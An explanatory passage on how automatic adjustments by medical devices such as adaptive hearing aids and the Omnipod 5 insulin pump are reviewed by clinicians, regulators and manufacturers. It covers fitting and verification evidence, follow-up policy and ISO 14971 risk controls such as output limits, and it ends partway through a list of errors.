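# Clinician review of automatic adjustments by medical devices: when it is required and what takes its place

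## Automatic adjustment and the kinds of clinician review

Many medical devices make automatic adjustments during use, meaning that they change their own output or settings without a person approving the change. A hearing aid turns down background noise when its wearer walks into a restaurant. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor delivers a little more or less insulin every few minutes, and some implanted stimulators alter their pulses in response to signals from the heart or brain. Clinicians choose these devices, set them up, and see the patient again weeks or months later, so they are not present for the adjustments, which can number in the hundreds each day.

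A clinician cannot review every adjustment a fast device makes because there are too many, although it is natural to expect such review, since a doctor who changes a dose by hand is responsible for that change. It is harder to decide what should be reviewed instead and who should review it, and the answer may differ between a hearing aid and an insulin pump.

Four parties influence how a device adjusts itself. The manufacturer, the company legally responsible for the device, designs the automatic functions and builds in limits on them. A clinician decides who gets the device and with what starting settings. In hearing care this is the audiology provider, the clinic or professional who assesses hearing and selects, fits and follows up hearing devices. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether the device may be sold and which later changes need new permission.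 The patient may also control part of the treatment. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 study of children and teenagers on one automated pump, the pump ran in its automatic mode for a median of 97% of the time, yet the users or their families still ordered a median of 4.7 doses a day.

The manufacturer's part in this is called risk management, a documented process of finding hazards, estimating and reducing the risks, and watching for new ones once people are using the device. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body of national regulators, assigns this work to manufacturers. They are to reduce risks to an acceptable level and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The draft covers devices that use AI, but the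 same basic process applies to every other medical device, including a pump that runs a fixed formula. The audiology provider makes a different decision, called the suitability judgement, about whether this device, with its known limits, is right for this person.

### Three things called "adaptive"

People call a device "adaptive" when its output responds to its surroundings, when it learns its wearer's needs, or when its manufacturer updates its software. The case for clinician review is different for each kind of adaptation. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, a 2026 paper comparing American and European rules, argues that how often a system changes through learning or updates, and how much of it changes, affects whether anyone can feasibly oversee it.

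Most modern hearing aids, like the one in the restaurant, have an "automatic" program that picks settings to suit the sound scene. In some aids, a deep neural network (a layered model that gets its rules from training data) picks the settings, according to the 2026 review *Hearing Aids*. Neural networks also reduce noise. The Phonak aids in *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening*, a 2026 experiment with hearing-aid users, contain a network with 4.5 million parameters, which its developers trained on 22 million sound samples to separate speech from noise. They finished the training before anyone put the aid on. What the wearer hears changes from minute to minute because the incoming sound changes, even if the aid's rules stay exactly as they were in the factory.

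Software of that kind is a locked algorithm. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, gives the usual test: a locked algorithm returns the same result each time it receives the same input, however long the device has been in use. The FDA's examples range from look-up tables and decision trees to complex classifiers, so even a very elaborate model can be locked.

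An algorithm that learns one wearer's needs fails this test. One example is the Omnipod 5, a tubeless insulin pump from the US company Insulet. It sticks to the skin with a disposable part, the Pod, which the wearer usually replaces at least every 72 hours. At each replacement the system calculates a new base rate of insulin from the wearer's needs over the previous six days, with a "fading memory" of the older ones, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes societies. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* adds that the rate generally settles after two or three Pods, or six to nine days, and that the algorithm is constrained during the first Pod for safety. Two people who leave a clinic with identical settings can therefore have different base rates two weeks later,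 without anyone having changed the settings on either pump.

Software updates are a separate case. In June 2026, Insulet began sending a new version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm over the air to all new and existing US users. It added a lower glucose target of 100 mg/dL and changes meant to keep the pump in automatic mode during long periods of high glucose. The update changed the algorithm for everyone, but Insulet had planned the changes, and the FDA had examined and cleared them in December 2025, before any customer's pump ran them.

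The same pump is therefore subject to all three kinds of change. It adjusts the dose every five minutes as glucose levels change and the base rate every few days as it gathers data on the wearer, and Insulet occasionally changes the algorithm itself.

None of this depends on whether a device uses machine learning. The Phonak network does, but nothing in its description indicates that it learns from the wearer. The Omnipod's base rate does change with the wearer, but the published account describes a running calculation over recent insulin use, not a trained model. Some hearing-aid software combines machine learning with learning in use. *Technology that fits you and your life*, a guide from Australia's National Acoustic Laboratories, describes aids that track when and how a wearer changes the volume and work out that person's preferences over time. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in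 *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, warn against assuming that a brain stimulator that senses and responds must be AI. Many such devices could run on a fixed threshold.

The distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms is also less clear than the FDA's test suggests. The Omnipod pump is locked if six days of insulin history count as part of the input, because its formula is then fixed, but adaptive if the base rate counts as one of the algorithm's own parameters. The second reading is the useful one for a clinician, who would want to know that the same glucose trace can lead to a different dose in week four than on day one.

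Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a list of future changes in advance. The FDA wants the plan to state whether each change will be global (the same on every device) or local (different for a particular clinic or patient), and whether software or people will put it into effect. Here, "automatic" means that software alters the AI model itself. A hearing aid that cuts noise in a restaurant is adjusting automatically, but the FDA would not call this an automatic change. China is stricter about learning. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), its regulator does not currently let an AI device learn while in use, so the algorithm has to stay locked between registered updates.

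### From the single decision to the whole population

"Clinician review" covers at least as many things as "adaptive" does. They differ in how close the reviewer stands to the individual decision.

Approval before each action is the closest form of review. The device proposes a change and a person accepts or refuses it, so strictly speaking the adjustment is no longer automatic. That person need not be a clinician. In a phone app from the hearing-aid maker Signia, the wearer reports a problem, the app offers a changed setting, and the wearer keeps or rejects it without an audiologist approving the change. A neural network learns from the wearers' answers, as Signia's *AI Assistant Improves Both Wearer Outcomes and Clinical Efficiency* (2021) describes. More than 150,000 wearers had used the app by the time of a company analysis on AudiologyOnline.

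A clinician could instead check each action afterwards. This is still individual review, since one clinician looks at one automated decision about one patient. But the device has already delivered the dose or sound, so the check can only improve what happens next.

In periodic review, the clinician looks at a summary of many decisions at set intervals and judges whether the pattern is acceptable, without examining each decision. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* gives an example from a diabetes trial. During a 12-day run-in, a member of the team reviewed each participant's pump and sensor data after 6 days and after 12, and changed the settings where glucose had run significantly high or low. The participants were still using their own pumps at that stage, so the trial illustrates the method but doesn't show how well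 it catches an automated system's mistakes. Hearing aids can also log data, and *Real-World Hearing Aid Usage Patterns and Smartphone Connectivity* suggests that audiologists could use remote logs of how and when a patient wears the aids to give more detailed advice.

Review by exception takes even less clinician time, because a clinician looks only at cases that an alert or a rule singles out. How well it works depends on the rule. Harm goes unreviewed if the rule flags too few cases, and staff stop reading the alerts if it flags too many, a risk that IMDRF lists as alert fatigue.

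The clinician judges whether a device suits a patient before there is any automated decision to review. The clinician usually helps choose the starting settings at the same time, but some of these may apply for a much shorter time than the suitability judgement. For example, a new Omnipod 5 user and a clinician together enter settings that include a target glucose, a 24-hour base profile, and maximum doses. The pump uses the base profile to start the first Pod. After that, its automatic delivery follows a rate it has calculated itself instead of the profile.

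Furthest from the individual is monitoring of a whole population of users, which mostly falls to the manufacturer. Insulet has compared data from 403 people with type 1 diabetes before and after they moved from a glucose target of 150 mg/dL to one of 110. Median time in the healthy range improved by 11.8%, and time below 70 mg/dL, where glucose is too low, went up by 0.23%. A clinic with twenty such patients would have trouble seeing a shift as small as that second one. On the other hand, a median over 403 people can look fine while one of them is having a bad month. (These are the company's own figures, and they stop at 110, short of the new target of 100.)

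### Counting the decisions

Suppose a health service did insist on individual review. A pump that computes a dose every five minutes makes 12 decisions an hour, or 288 a day. A clinic with 500 such patients would have 144,000 decisions to check every day. Allow ten seconds for each:

144,000 × 10 seconds = 1,440,000 seconds = 400 hours of checking per day.

That workload would require fifty people working eight-hour shifts without a break, weekends included, or one reviewer for every ten patients. Approval in advance would be harder than the total suggests, because about a hundred decisions would arrive each minute, day and night, and each would be out of date five minutes later.

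The inputs are rough, but even with much more favorable ones, clinicians could not practicably review every decision individually at anything like this rate. Ten seconds is already short for someone who has to take in a glucose trace, the insulin still active in the body and perhaps a meal, and at one second per decision the clinic would still need 40 hours a day. Some systems adjust less often than the Omnipod. The one in *Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia According to Type of Diabetes* computes a new rate every 8 to 12 minutes, which makes 120 to 180 decisions per patient per day and reduces the clinic's daily load to between about 167 and 250 hours. Counting only the 97% of the day that the young Omnipod users spent in automatic mode reduces the original 400 hours to 388.

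Some decisions may still need review, because the sum counts decisions without measuring how dangerous they are. A clinic that checked one decision in a hundred would spend four hours a day on it. That is a substantial but manageable workload, and a good rule for choosing which decisions to check would be worth more than the time spent. The workload also depends on the kind of change. The Omnipod recalculates its base rate only when the wearer changes the Pod. At one Pod every three days, 500 patients produce about 167 new base rates a day, and a clinician could glance at all of them in under half an hour. Spending five minutes on each would take 14 hours, which two people could share. These figures do not show whether patients would benefit. A software update is a single change, however many people receive it, so reviewers can spend months examining it.

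Noise reduction in a hearing aid changes the sound as it arrives, so there is no separate decision every five minutes for a clinician to review. A conversation in a restaurant would be over before an audiologist could check the adjustments made during it. The audiologist can instead examine how the aid behaves in the places where the person needs to hear, and whether that behaviour suits them.

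## Prescription hearing aids: what the audiology provider decides and what the device decides

### From hearing test to first settings

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has trouble following her family's conversation over dinner. Her audiologist plays her pure tones through earphones, from low pitch to high, and makes each one softer until she no longer hears it. Her audiogram, which plots the softest level she can hear at each pitch, shows 25 decibels (dB) at 500 hertz (Hz), 35 at 1,000, 50 at 2,000 and 65 at 4,000. A young adult with good hearing would be near zero throughout. Her average is about 44 dB, a moderate loss, and the loss is greatest at the high pitches that carry consonants such as "s" and "f".

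The aid can't add the missing 65 dB to every sound, because loud sounds are nearly as loud to her as to anybody else. Instead, the audiologist uses a prescription formula, which turns the audiogram into a target amount of amplification, called gain, at each pitch for soft, average and loud sounds. HearingTracker's *NAL-NL3 and New Modules Introduced for More Precise and Personalized Hearing Aid* calls NAL-NL2, from the National Acoustic Laboratories (NAL), the most widely used formula. NAL launched its successor, NAL-NL3, on September 22, 2025, according to HHTM's *NAL Shares Behind-the-Scenes Look at Development of NAL-NL3* (2025). The Danish manufacturer GN announced on AudiologyOnline in March 2026 that it was the first to build NAL-NL3 into fitting software. The main alternative is the Desired Sensation Level (DSL) method. Its first software, for fitting young children, dates from 1991,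 according to the National Centre for Audiology's *The Desired Sensation Level Prescription*. The current version, DSL 5, also covers adults.

NAL-NL3 draws on machine-learning models that its developers trained on millions of real-world fittings, as Pang, Kitterick and Edwards explain in *Why Do HCPs Need NAL-NL3?*. The audiologist applies the formula in the clinic on the day of the fitting, and the paper doesn't describe it learning from the wearer afterwards. The audiologist can also add optional modules. One lowers gain in noisy places for comfort. Another gives a little gain to people who have normal audiograms but struggle in noise, so that directional microphones and noise reduction can take effect.

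Soft sounds need more gain than loud ones, and compression provides it. Suppose soft speech reaches the aid at 50 dB and gets 25 dB of gain, while a shout at 80 dB gets only 10. The two come out at 75 and 90 dB, so the 30 dB gap shrinks to 15, a compression ratio of 2 to 1. The gain can change within a sentence, but the rule that sets it stays the same. In *Research QuickTakes, Volume 11*, a Signia-sponsored review, Mueller and Taylor (2026) recall that thirty years ago audiologists programmed compression themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer.

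The audiologist also sets the maximum output. Under the same 2-to-1 rule, a tray hitting the floor at 100 dB would reach the woman at 100. If she finds anything above 97 unbearable, the audiologist might set the maximum at 95, which the automatic functions then cannot exceed. The audiologist needs a separate test to find the level at which sound becomes uncomfortable for her at several pitches. Mueller and Taylor call a maximum set without this test "a shot in the dark".

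### What the aid changes on its own

*Inside the AI Engines Powering 2026's Premium Hearing Aids* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that all six major brands released new AI-powered platforms in 2026. Suppose the woman gets one of them, the Phonak Eon. Its scene classifier, AutoSense OS AI 8.0, analyzes her surroundings 700 times a second, or about 25 million times over ten hours of wear, and turns on features to suit them. Christine Jones, an audiologist at Phonak's parent company Sonova, told Hamilton that the system works out the wearer's "most likely listening intent". A mistake about the woman's intent is hard to find afterwards, because a recording of the restaurant would not show whether she wanted to hear her husband or the couple at the next table.

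Oticon's new hearing aid, the Reveal, runs two neural networks at once instead of having separate modes. One enhances speech and the other preserves the sounds around it, and the aid continuously adjusts the balance between them as the surroundings change. Susanna Løve of Oticon told Hamilton that quick changes in gain from AI processing can make it harder for an aid to control feedback, the whistle that occurs when an aid picks up its own output. Oticon therefore built a new feedback manager to go with the networks, so one automatic function manages a problem that another can cause.

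According to the companies, the device makes all of these adjustments in response to sound. Neither Jones nor Løve describes a network that learns from the wearer, so the classifier and the networks are best treated as locked.

Hearing aids with directional microphones, an older idea, compare what arrives at two or more microphones and turn down sound from some directions, usually from behind. Newer versions also track the people talking. Signia's RealTime Conversation Enhancement estimates where nearby speakers are and separates them from distant voices. In a study that Mueller and Taylor review, Folkeard and colleagues (2024) had experienced wearers listen to a conversation in a shopping mall food court, both with this feature and with Signia's plainer directional processing. The wearers rated the new version higher on five of ten statements, including those about understanding and listening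 effort, and preferred it on all seven points of comparison. Mueller and Taylor describe the method as acoustic scene analysis, and they do not include Signia among the four brands they list as having neural-network noise reduction in February 2026.

Those four were Oticon, Phonak, ReSound and Starkey. Neural-network noise reduction uses about 200% more power than other kinds, so the manufacturer has to limit when the aid turns it on. The network may also remove part of the speech or make it warble if the sound doesn't resemble its training data, as may happen with an unusual voice, an accent, music or a new kind of noise.

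The trials that Mueller and Taylor review are all of first-generation systems, and the results are mixed:

- Christensen and colleagues (2024) had 40 experienced wearers use two Oticon aids for 14 days each, one with a neural network and one with older noise reduction. Across 3,614 ratings in daily life, average satisfaction did not differ. With the network, though, satisfaction held steady as the noise got worse.
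- Saoji and colleagues (2024) tested Phonak's network on ten adults with severe loss. They recognized 20 to 32% more of the sentences in noise than with the aid's program for calm places.
- Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) tested Starkey's on 20 wearers and found small gains against a babble of voices. Against a steady noise with the pitch profile of speech they found none, probably because the developers had not trained the network on it.

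In the Phonak trial, the researchers switched the network on by hand, although the aid would have left it off in a room as quiet as the one they used. The trial therefore shows what the network can do, but provides little evidence of how wearers fare when the aid decides whether to use it. Mueller and Taylor conclude that these networks do not yet beat older methods for most wearers in most places, although they expect that to change. The 2026 platforms are newer than any tested in these trials.

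According to NAL, hearing aids that learn a wearer's preferences can in time begin to change the volume and program automatically. After a few months, the woman's aids could adjust differently in the same restaurant than they did on the first day, and her audiologist would not have specifically approved either behavior.

AI assistants let wearers describe a problem in words. In TeleHear AI, which the Starkey brand Audibel described in September 2025, the wearer types the problem into a phone app. A generative AI model identifies the topic and proposes a setting. As in Signia's app, the wearer keeps or rejects the setting without a clinician. Audibel retrained the model between the first test and the later ones, so this change came from the manufacturer and not from the model learning during use.

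The evidence for TeleHear AI comes from the company itself. Mehraei, Meyer and colleagues report in *TeleHear AI* that 12 wearers listened to recorded scenes in a laboratory and judged the suggested setting better in 87% of 70 comparisons. Ten others used the assistant at home for two weeks and said the change helped in 77% of the 31 sessions they gave feedback on. The researchers had deliberately done little or no fine-tuning at the start, so the assistant had more to correct than it would after a careful fitting. In a second home trial, only 11 of 19 experienced wearers used the assistant. Five of their 25 sessions over two weeks produced a suggested sound setting, and the rest were questions such as how to adjust the streaming volume. Nobody in the first study reported a new or worse problem, but the study was so small that it could easily have missed a rare one.

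### Deciding whether the aid suits the person

Before any of these functions starts work, the audiology provider has to judge whether the woman should have hearing aids at all, and which ones. Part of that is spotting ear disease, since a louder signal can hide a symptom that needs treatment. The FDA's labelling rule for prescription hearing aids tells the seller to advise a prompt visit to a doctor, preferably an ear specialist, for anyone who has:

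- a visible deformity of the ear, from birth or from injury;
- fluid, pus or blood coming out of the ear in the past six months;
- pain or discomfort in the ear;
- a history of excessive ear wax, or a suspicion that something is in the ear canal;
- dizziness, recent or long-standing;
- sudden, quickly worsening or fluctuating hearing loss in the past six months;
- hearing loss or ringing in one ear only, or a noticeable difference between the ears;
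- an air-bone gap of 15 dB or more at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 Hz.

The air-bone gap is a test result. The audiologist repeats the tones through a vibrator on the skull, which bypasses the outer and middle ear. A patient who hears much better that way has a blockage or some other fault before the inner ear, and a doctor may be able to treat it. Sudden loss is the most urgent sign. In Britain, a draft standard in NICE's *Consultation summary report* calls for immediate or urgent specialist care when hearing goes suddenly or worsens fast. (NICE is the body that writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service, the NHS.)

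More than 90% of British adults with hearing loss have the sensorineural type, caused by a fault in the inner ear or the auditory nerve, and conventional hearing aids are the usual treatment. When the loss is severe, the provider must consider a cochlear implant, which stimulates the nerve directly. Under many guidelines, patients qualify for one if they score below a cutoff, such as 60%, on a speech test while wearing their hearing aids. Mueller and Taylor point out that neural-network noise reduction could lift some patients over that cutoff and delay or rule out an implant. If the audiologist switches the network on by hand for the test, the score may reflect help that the patient won't get at the dinner table.

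Children need more caution. In the United States, a person under 18 must still have a medical evaluation before getting hearing aids, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *The Audiologist's Guide to Hearing Aids, Personal Sound Amplification Products, Hearables* (2018, updated 2023). Matching the prescribed target closely may also matter more for children. In a study summarized by Mueller and Taylor, Wiseman and colleagues (2024) compared 307 children by how far their aids were from that target. Those within 3 dB had a better grasp of word forms and sentence structure than those further off, but their speech recognition and vocabulary were no different. A small child cannot explain that an aid sounds wrong, so the parents have to notice the problem.

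The same difficulty comes up with adults. A wearer needs the dexterity to seat an aid in the ear and change or charge its battery, and the memory to do it every day. Leverton, Oliver and colleagues (2026) recount in *Hearing Aids, Research and Public Involvement* that around a quarter of the people who came to information stands or maintenance sessions at one British venue in 2012 did not know basics such as how to clean an aid or change its battery. Someone with dementia may manage these tasks with a carer's help but still be unable to tell anyone that voices become inaudible in the day room. An aid with fewer or milder automatic functions could be safer for such a person, because bad settings are usually found when the wearer complains. Even an attentive first-time wearer has no earlier aid for comparison and may assume that a poor setting is how hearing aids normally sound.

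Some people assessed for hearing aids don't get them, either because the provider turns them away or because they decline. *Variations in Adult Hearing Aid Fitting Rates across NHS FAMOUS Trial Sites* (Wild, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,458 of 11,877 assessments at 36 NHS services, or 71%, led to a fitting. The median service fitted 76%. Services attributed the rest to normal hearing, a need for medical care first, local eligibility rules, and patients who declined or never came back. The suitability judgement also depends partly on the clinic. Several services with high fitting rates encouraged people to try an aid because the decision was easy to reverse, while one with a low rate used decision aids to keep hearing aids from going unused.

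### Checking the output in the ear

The prescription is a target, and whether an aid reaches it depends on the shape of the ear canal and on the manufacturer's software, which proposes the starting settings (the "first fit"). To check, the audiologist slides a thin tube connected to a microphone into the canal beside the aid, plays recorded speech at several levels and compares the sound level measured there with the target. This takes about seven minutes of a typical 60-minute NHS fitting (Almufarrij, Dillon and Munro, 2021, *Does Probe-Tube Verification of Real-Ear Hearing Aid Amplification Characteristics Improve Outcomes*).

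Professional guidelines recommend the check, and the NHS includes it in its standard care for new users. Elsewhere many providers skip it, though the figures are all weak and the better ones are old. Valente, Oeding and colleagues, in *Differences in Word and Phoneme Recognition in Quiet, Sentence Recognition in Noise*, put the share of audiologists who did not routinely do it at 70 to 80% in 2018. Similarly, manufacturers' trainers who visit clinics daily estimated in 2014 that no more than 20 to 30% verified their fittings. A published survey found that about 60% did, but only 88 of the 1,220 audiologists approached had replied, and Mueller and Taylor suspect that those who skip the check also skip the survey. They add that many providers who do measure then leave the manufacturer's default unchanged.

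How much this matters depends on how wrong the first fit is. In 2012 Aazh and colleagues found that only 29% of aids came within 10 dB of the NAL targets when the software was supposedly set to them. Manufacturers tend to undershoot at high pitches, which reduces whistling and makes the aid more pleasant on the first day. For slightly soft speech, recent default fittings from three big manufacturers still missed by 5 to 10 dB in many places and by as much as 15. (NAL trained its new formula on real-world fittings, and its developers' article does not mention how many of those anyone had checked in the ear.)

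Newer results are more favorable to the manufacturers. Almufarrij and colleagues (2024) measured 456 ears of 256 new users with mild to moderate loss, before and after audiologists adjusted the first fit. The typical distance from target hardly changed, except at 4,000 Hz, where it shrank by 3 dB. But all the aids came from one manufacturer, and the researchers tested only speech of average loudness, for which first fits are usually most accurate.

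*Initial High-Frequency Amplification Accuracy Predicts Long-Term Hearing Aid Fitting Outcomes* (Kim and Jung, 2026) followed 426 ears in Seoul for about a year. At the first fitting, the gap between measured and target gain averaged 7 dB at 1,000 Hz and 16 dB at 6,000 Hz. Ears with a larger initial gap at 6,000 Hz tended to be further from target a year later, but the link was weak. A gap 10 dB larger at the start went with an average error about 1.3 dB larger at the end. These patients had aids from 2017 to 2020, and some may simply have disliked high-pitched sound throughout.

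A closer match to target matters little if the wearer hears no better. Almufarrij and colleagues reviewed the trials up to January 2020. They found six, all crossover studies in which each person tried both the first fit and a verified fit, and could combine the results of five. Verification moderately improved understanding of speech in quiet (0.59 standard deviations), with small improvements in noise (0.15) and in wearers' own ratings of their listening (0.22). The share of participants whose final preference was the verified fit was 52 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the first fit. The evidence ranged from high to very low quality. None of the six trials measured hearing-related quality of life, the outcome the reviewers had most wanted.

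Trials have differed on whether new users prefer the verified fit to the first fit. In a 2018 double-blind trial of 24 first-time users by Valente's group, four out of five preferred the verified fit, The Hearing Review reported. A later double-blind trial gave 45 new users both fits as two programs in the same aids and asked them to compare the two every day. Only ten (22%) preferred the verified fit. The results probably differ because the patients and software did. Valente's patients had moderately severe hearing loss. The later group had mild to moderate loss, and their first fits were already close to target, with the verified fit only about 3 dB closer at high pitches. When the fits are this similar, comfort can decide which one wearers prefer. Kim and Jung note that those who chose the first fit mostly did so for comfort and those who chose the verified fit for clarity, and argue that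 wearers had too little time to get used to the sharper sound.

For the woman with a 44 dB loss, then, verification may make no noticeable difference if her aid's first fit is good, but her audiologist can't know whether it is without measuring. As a compromise, Almufarrij's group suggested in 2024 that audiologists measure everyone and adjust the aid only when the error exceeds an agreed limit, which is a form of review by exception.

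Amlani (2025) is more critical of skipping verification. He reviewed the charts of 638 hearing aid wearers at seven clinics. Those whose providers relied on the first fit had worse results than those who received best-practice care, and even than those who fitted over-the-counter aids themselves. The groups were not randomized and the self-fitters were younger, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a trial would be. Mueller and Taylor, who report the study, still consider it strong support for verification.

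The check is also becoming automatic. In many clinics, the probe microphone can now send its readings to the fitting software, which adjusts the gain until it reaches the target. Brand (2025) tested this with aids from four manufacturers, and the average error was under 5 dB in all but one case, although 70% of the measurements came from a manikin. The audiologist needs to know whose target the software is using. If it is the manufacturer's own lower-gain version of the NAL formula, the measurement will show that the aid meets the target even though it is still too quiet.

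Even a perfect check measures only how the aid amplifies recorded speech in a quiet clinic, so it can't show what the woman will hear when a noise-reduction network processes her husband's voice in a restaurant.

### After the fitting

The woman finds that out at home, and NICE recommends offering new users an appointment six to twelve weeks after the fitting. In the meantime the aids can keep a log, which according to NAL records average hours of use, volume and program choices, and the kinds of places the wearer has been in. NICE's *Quality statement 6* mentions such logs as a source of usage figures. A log can show that she has stopped wearing the aids, but not which setting made her stop.

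About 30% of people who receive hearing aids wear them only some of the time and another 20% never wear them, according to *Protocol for a cluster randomised controlled trial comparing structured Follow-up And Monitoring* (Munro, Armitage and colleagues, 2025). The reasons are often easy to fix, such as discomfort in the ear, the sound of one's own voice or sounds that are too loud. But NICE's guideline committee found no relevant studies of monitoring and follow-up in new adult users. Evidence on remote care is also limited. In *Remote or in-clinic?*, Lett, Welch and Dobson (2024) designed a double-blind crossover trial with 60 experienced wearers to compare remote fitting with fitting in the clinic. They point out that probe-microphone measurement requires a visit, so a remote adjustment normally goes unchecked.

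With so little evidence, the NHS has been cutting back on follow-up. In December 2022 it published a plan to shorten audiology waiting lists, partly by reducing unnecessary follow-up. Leverton and colleagues report that later guidance suggested new hearing-aid users did not need routine follow-up. The Royal Free London's *Audiology patient-initiated follow-up (PIFU)* service gives patients 12 months of open access to the clinic instead of regular visits, and they make an appointment if something worries them.

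There is a reasonable case against giving everyone a follow-up appointment. Audiologists who fine-tune an aid based on a patient's immediate reaction make only minimal changes to gain, which may not improve results, according to work by Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues cited by Kim and Jung. *Do We Need Audiogram-Based Prescriptions?* (Almufarrij and Dillon, 2023), a review of seven studies, found no significant difference between fittings based on the audiogram and fittings that people chose by comparing settings. If the initial settings are good enough for most adults and later adjustments are tiny, follow-up appointments for everyone take time from people still waiting for their first appointment.

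Professional and patient groups argue for keeping clinicians involved. The British Academy of Audiology argues that every new adult user should have a follow-up at around six weeks and that leaving it to the patient is unsuitable. EFHOH and AEA's *Hearing Care Users and Professionals Joining Forces* (2024), a joint position of the European federations of hard-of-hearing people and of hearing aid professionals, goes further. It demands in-person care as a right, with a regulated professional selecting, fitting and adjusting the aids together with the user. It cites no studies, does not mention AI, and comes in part from people whose jobs are at stake, though the users' federation also signed it. Phonak's *Human in the Loop* does discuss AI, and promises that clinicians will stay central and will interpret what the software finds in client behavior. But this is a manufacturer's promise about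 clinic software, and it doesn't describe anyone reviewing what an aid does 700 times a second.

The BAA has the stronger argument on one point. Open access works only if people with a bad setting ask for help, and Munro and colleagues report that patients generally don't. That is the premise of their trial, FAMOUS, which randomized 36 NHS services to either their usual follow-up or a structured version. In the structured version, staff telephone every new user a week after the fitting and invite back anyone who wears the aids for less than an hour a day or has a serious problem. They then offer everyone a six-week appointment. The main outcome is self-reported daily hearing aid use after a year, and the team expects results in December 2026. Services that offered no routine follow-up could not take part, so the trial will compare more follow-up with less but won't show what happens without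 it.

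## How a hearing-aid manufacturer manages the risks of automatic adjustment

A wearer who never goes back to the clinic still has the protection that the manufacturer built into the aid. The manufacturer has to plan this protection before the first sale, without knowing who will wear the device. Manufacturers usually follow the method in ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. ISO confirmed the current edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), in March 2025.

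### From intended use to an estimate of risk

Senior managers first decide how the company will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The team writes the criteria into a plan before it estimates any risks, which makes it harder to change them later to suit the product. Next, the team describes the intended use: the medical purpose, the patients, the people who will operate the device, and where they will use it (van Vroonhoven, 2022, *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*). The patient description can include limits in dexterity or cognition, which are common among people who need hearing aids.

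The team also has to write down "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer doesn't intend but could predict from ordinary human behavior. This covers professionals as well as patients, so it includes an audiologist skipping a test because the waiting room is full.

The team next identifies the hazards. In a hearing aid, one hazard is loud sound. It becomes a hazardous situation when the aid misclassifies the surrounding sound and sends too much sound into the ear, which could cause pain or further hearing loss. The team treats each harm as a separate risk, with its own severity and probability. It can split the probability into the chance that the hazardous situation occurs (P1) and the chance that it then leads to harm (P2).

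Suppose that in one year 20% of wearers have a scene misread while the sound around them is loud, and that 5% of those wearers feel pain. (These figures are invented.)

P = P1 × P2 = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1,000 people in every 100,000 wearers.

If one in 10,000 of the affected wearers suffers lasting damage instead, the result is 0.20 × 0.0001 = 0.00002, or two people in 100,000. Van Vroonhoven warns against considering only the worst case, because a milder but frequent harm may be the larger risk. Manufacturers can base real estimates on experience with similar devices already on sale, so a company that hears little from wearers will also estimate its next product's risks badly.

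### Controls in a fixed order

When a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to design it out. For people with mild hearing loss, the aid could use a loudspeaker too weak to produce a harmful sound level. People with severe loss need a powerful loudspeaker, so for them the manufacturer turns to protective measures, such as a limit on the aid's maximum output. If the risk is still too high, the last option is information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training. Information is the weakest of the three because it only works if somebody reads it and acts on it.

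The manufacturer then checks that each measure works and estimates the risk that remains, called the residual risk. It also has to check that the measure hasn't created a new problem. For example, an output limit that is too low could squash loud speech. If the residual risk is unacceptable and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the benefits of the device. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the design, narrow the intended use (for example, by excluding small children) or abandon the product.

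Finally, the team considers all the residual risks together, since several small ones can add up. Van Vroonhoven gives the example of one measure that controls two risks. An output limit may protect a wearer from a misread scene and from a fault in the feedback manager, so if the limit failed, the wearer would be exposed to both.

### A misread scene at 90 decibels

Take a man with severe hearing loss whose aid gives 25 dB of gain even to loud sounds. A truck passes, and the noise reaches his aid at 90 dB. The scene classifier mistakes the street for a quiet room and adds 6 dB:

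90 + 25 + 6 = 121 dB.

His output limit is 110 dB, so the aid delivers 110. The limit works without detecting the mistake. In fact, the man would have heard 110 dB even if the classifier had been right, because 90 + 25 is already 115. The limit protects him less when the sound around him is softer. For simplicity, this table keeps the gain at 25 dB throughout:

| Sound arriving | Output, scene read correctly | Output, scene misread |
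|---|---|---|
| 90 dB | 110 dB (limited from 115) | 110 dB (limited from 121) |
| 80 dB | 105 dB | 110 dB (limited from 111) |
| 70 dB | 95 dB | 101 dB |

The limit has no effect in the last row. The man gets 6 dB more than his audiologist intended, which is about four times the sound power, for as long as the misreading lasts.

An output limit is a strong safeguard because the manufacturer doesn't have to foresee every way a classifier could go wrong. The manufacturer can play very loud sounds to the aid in every program and confirm that the output never exceeds the limit. This test works equally well for fixed rules, a locked network or software that learns from the wearer, provided that the software cannot change the limit.

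The manufacturer builds a limit on sound output into the hearing aid, and the audiology provider sets its value. EHIMA's *Best Practices for Secure Fitting of Hearing Devices* (2021), a cybersecurity paper from the European hearing-aid manufacturers' association, defines the hearing care professional as the person authorized to change safety-related settings. The limit protects the wearer only if it is set correctly. Suppose it is set at 110 dB for someone who finds anything above 104 dB painful, because nobody tested for this. The aid will stay within its limit but can still be painfully loud.

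### Where the manufacturer's knowledge ends

Some errors never come near the limit:

- **Too little amplification.** A colleague's voice reaches the man's aid at 60 dB and should come out at 85. The noise reduction treats the voice as noise and takes away 10 dB, so he gets 75 and misses the sentence.
- **A wrong hearing test.** The audiologist puts the earphones on the wrong way round, and each aid then amplifies for the other ear. A probe-tube check would not reveal the mistake, because the target comes from the same wrong audiogram.
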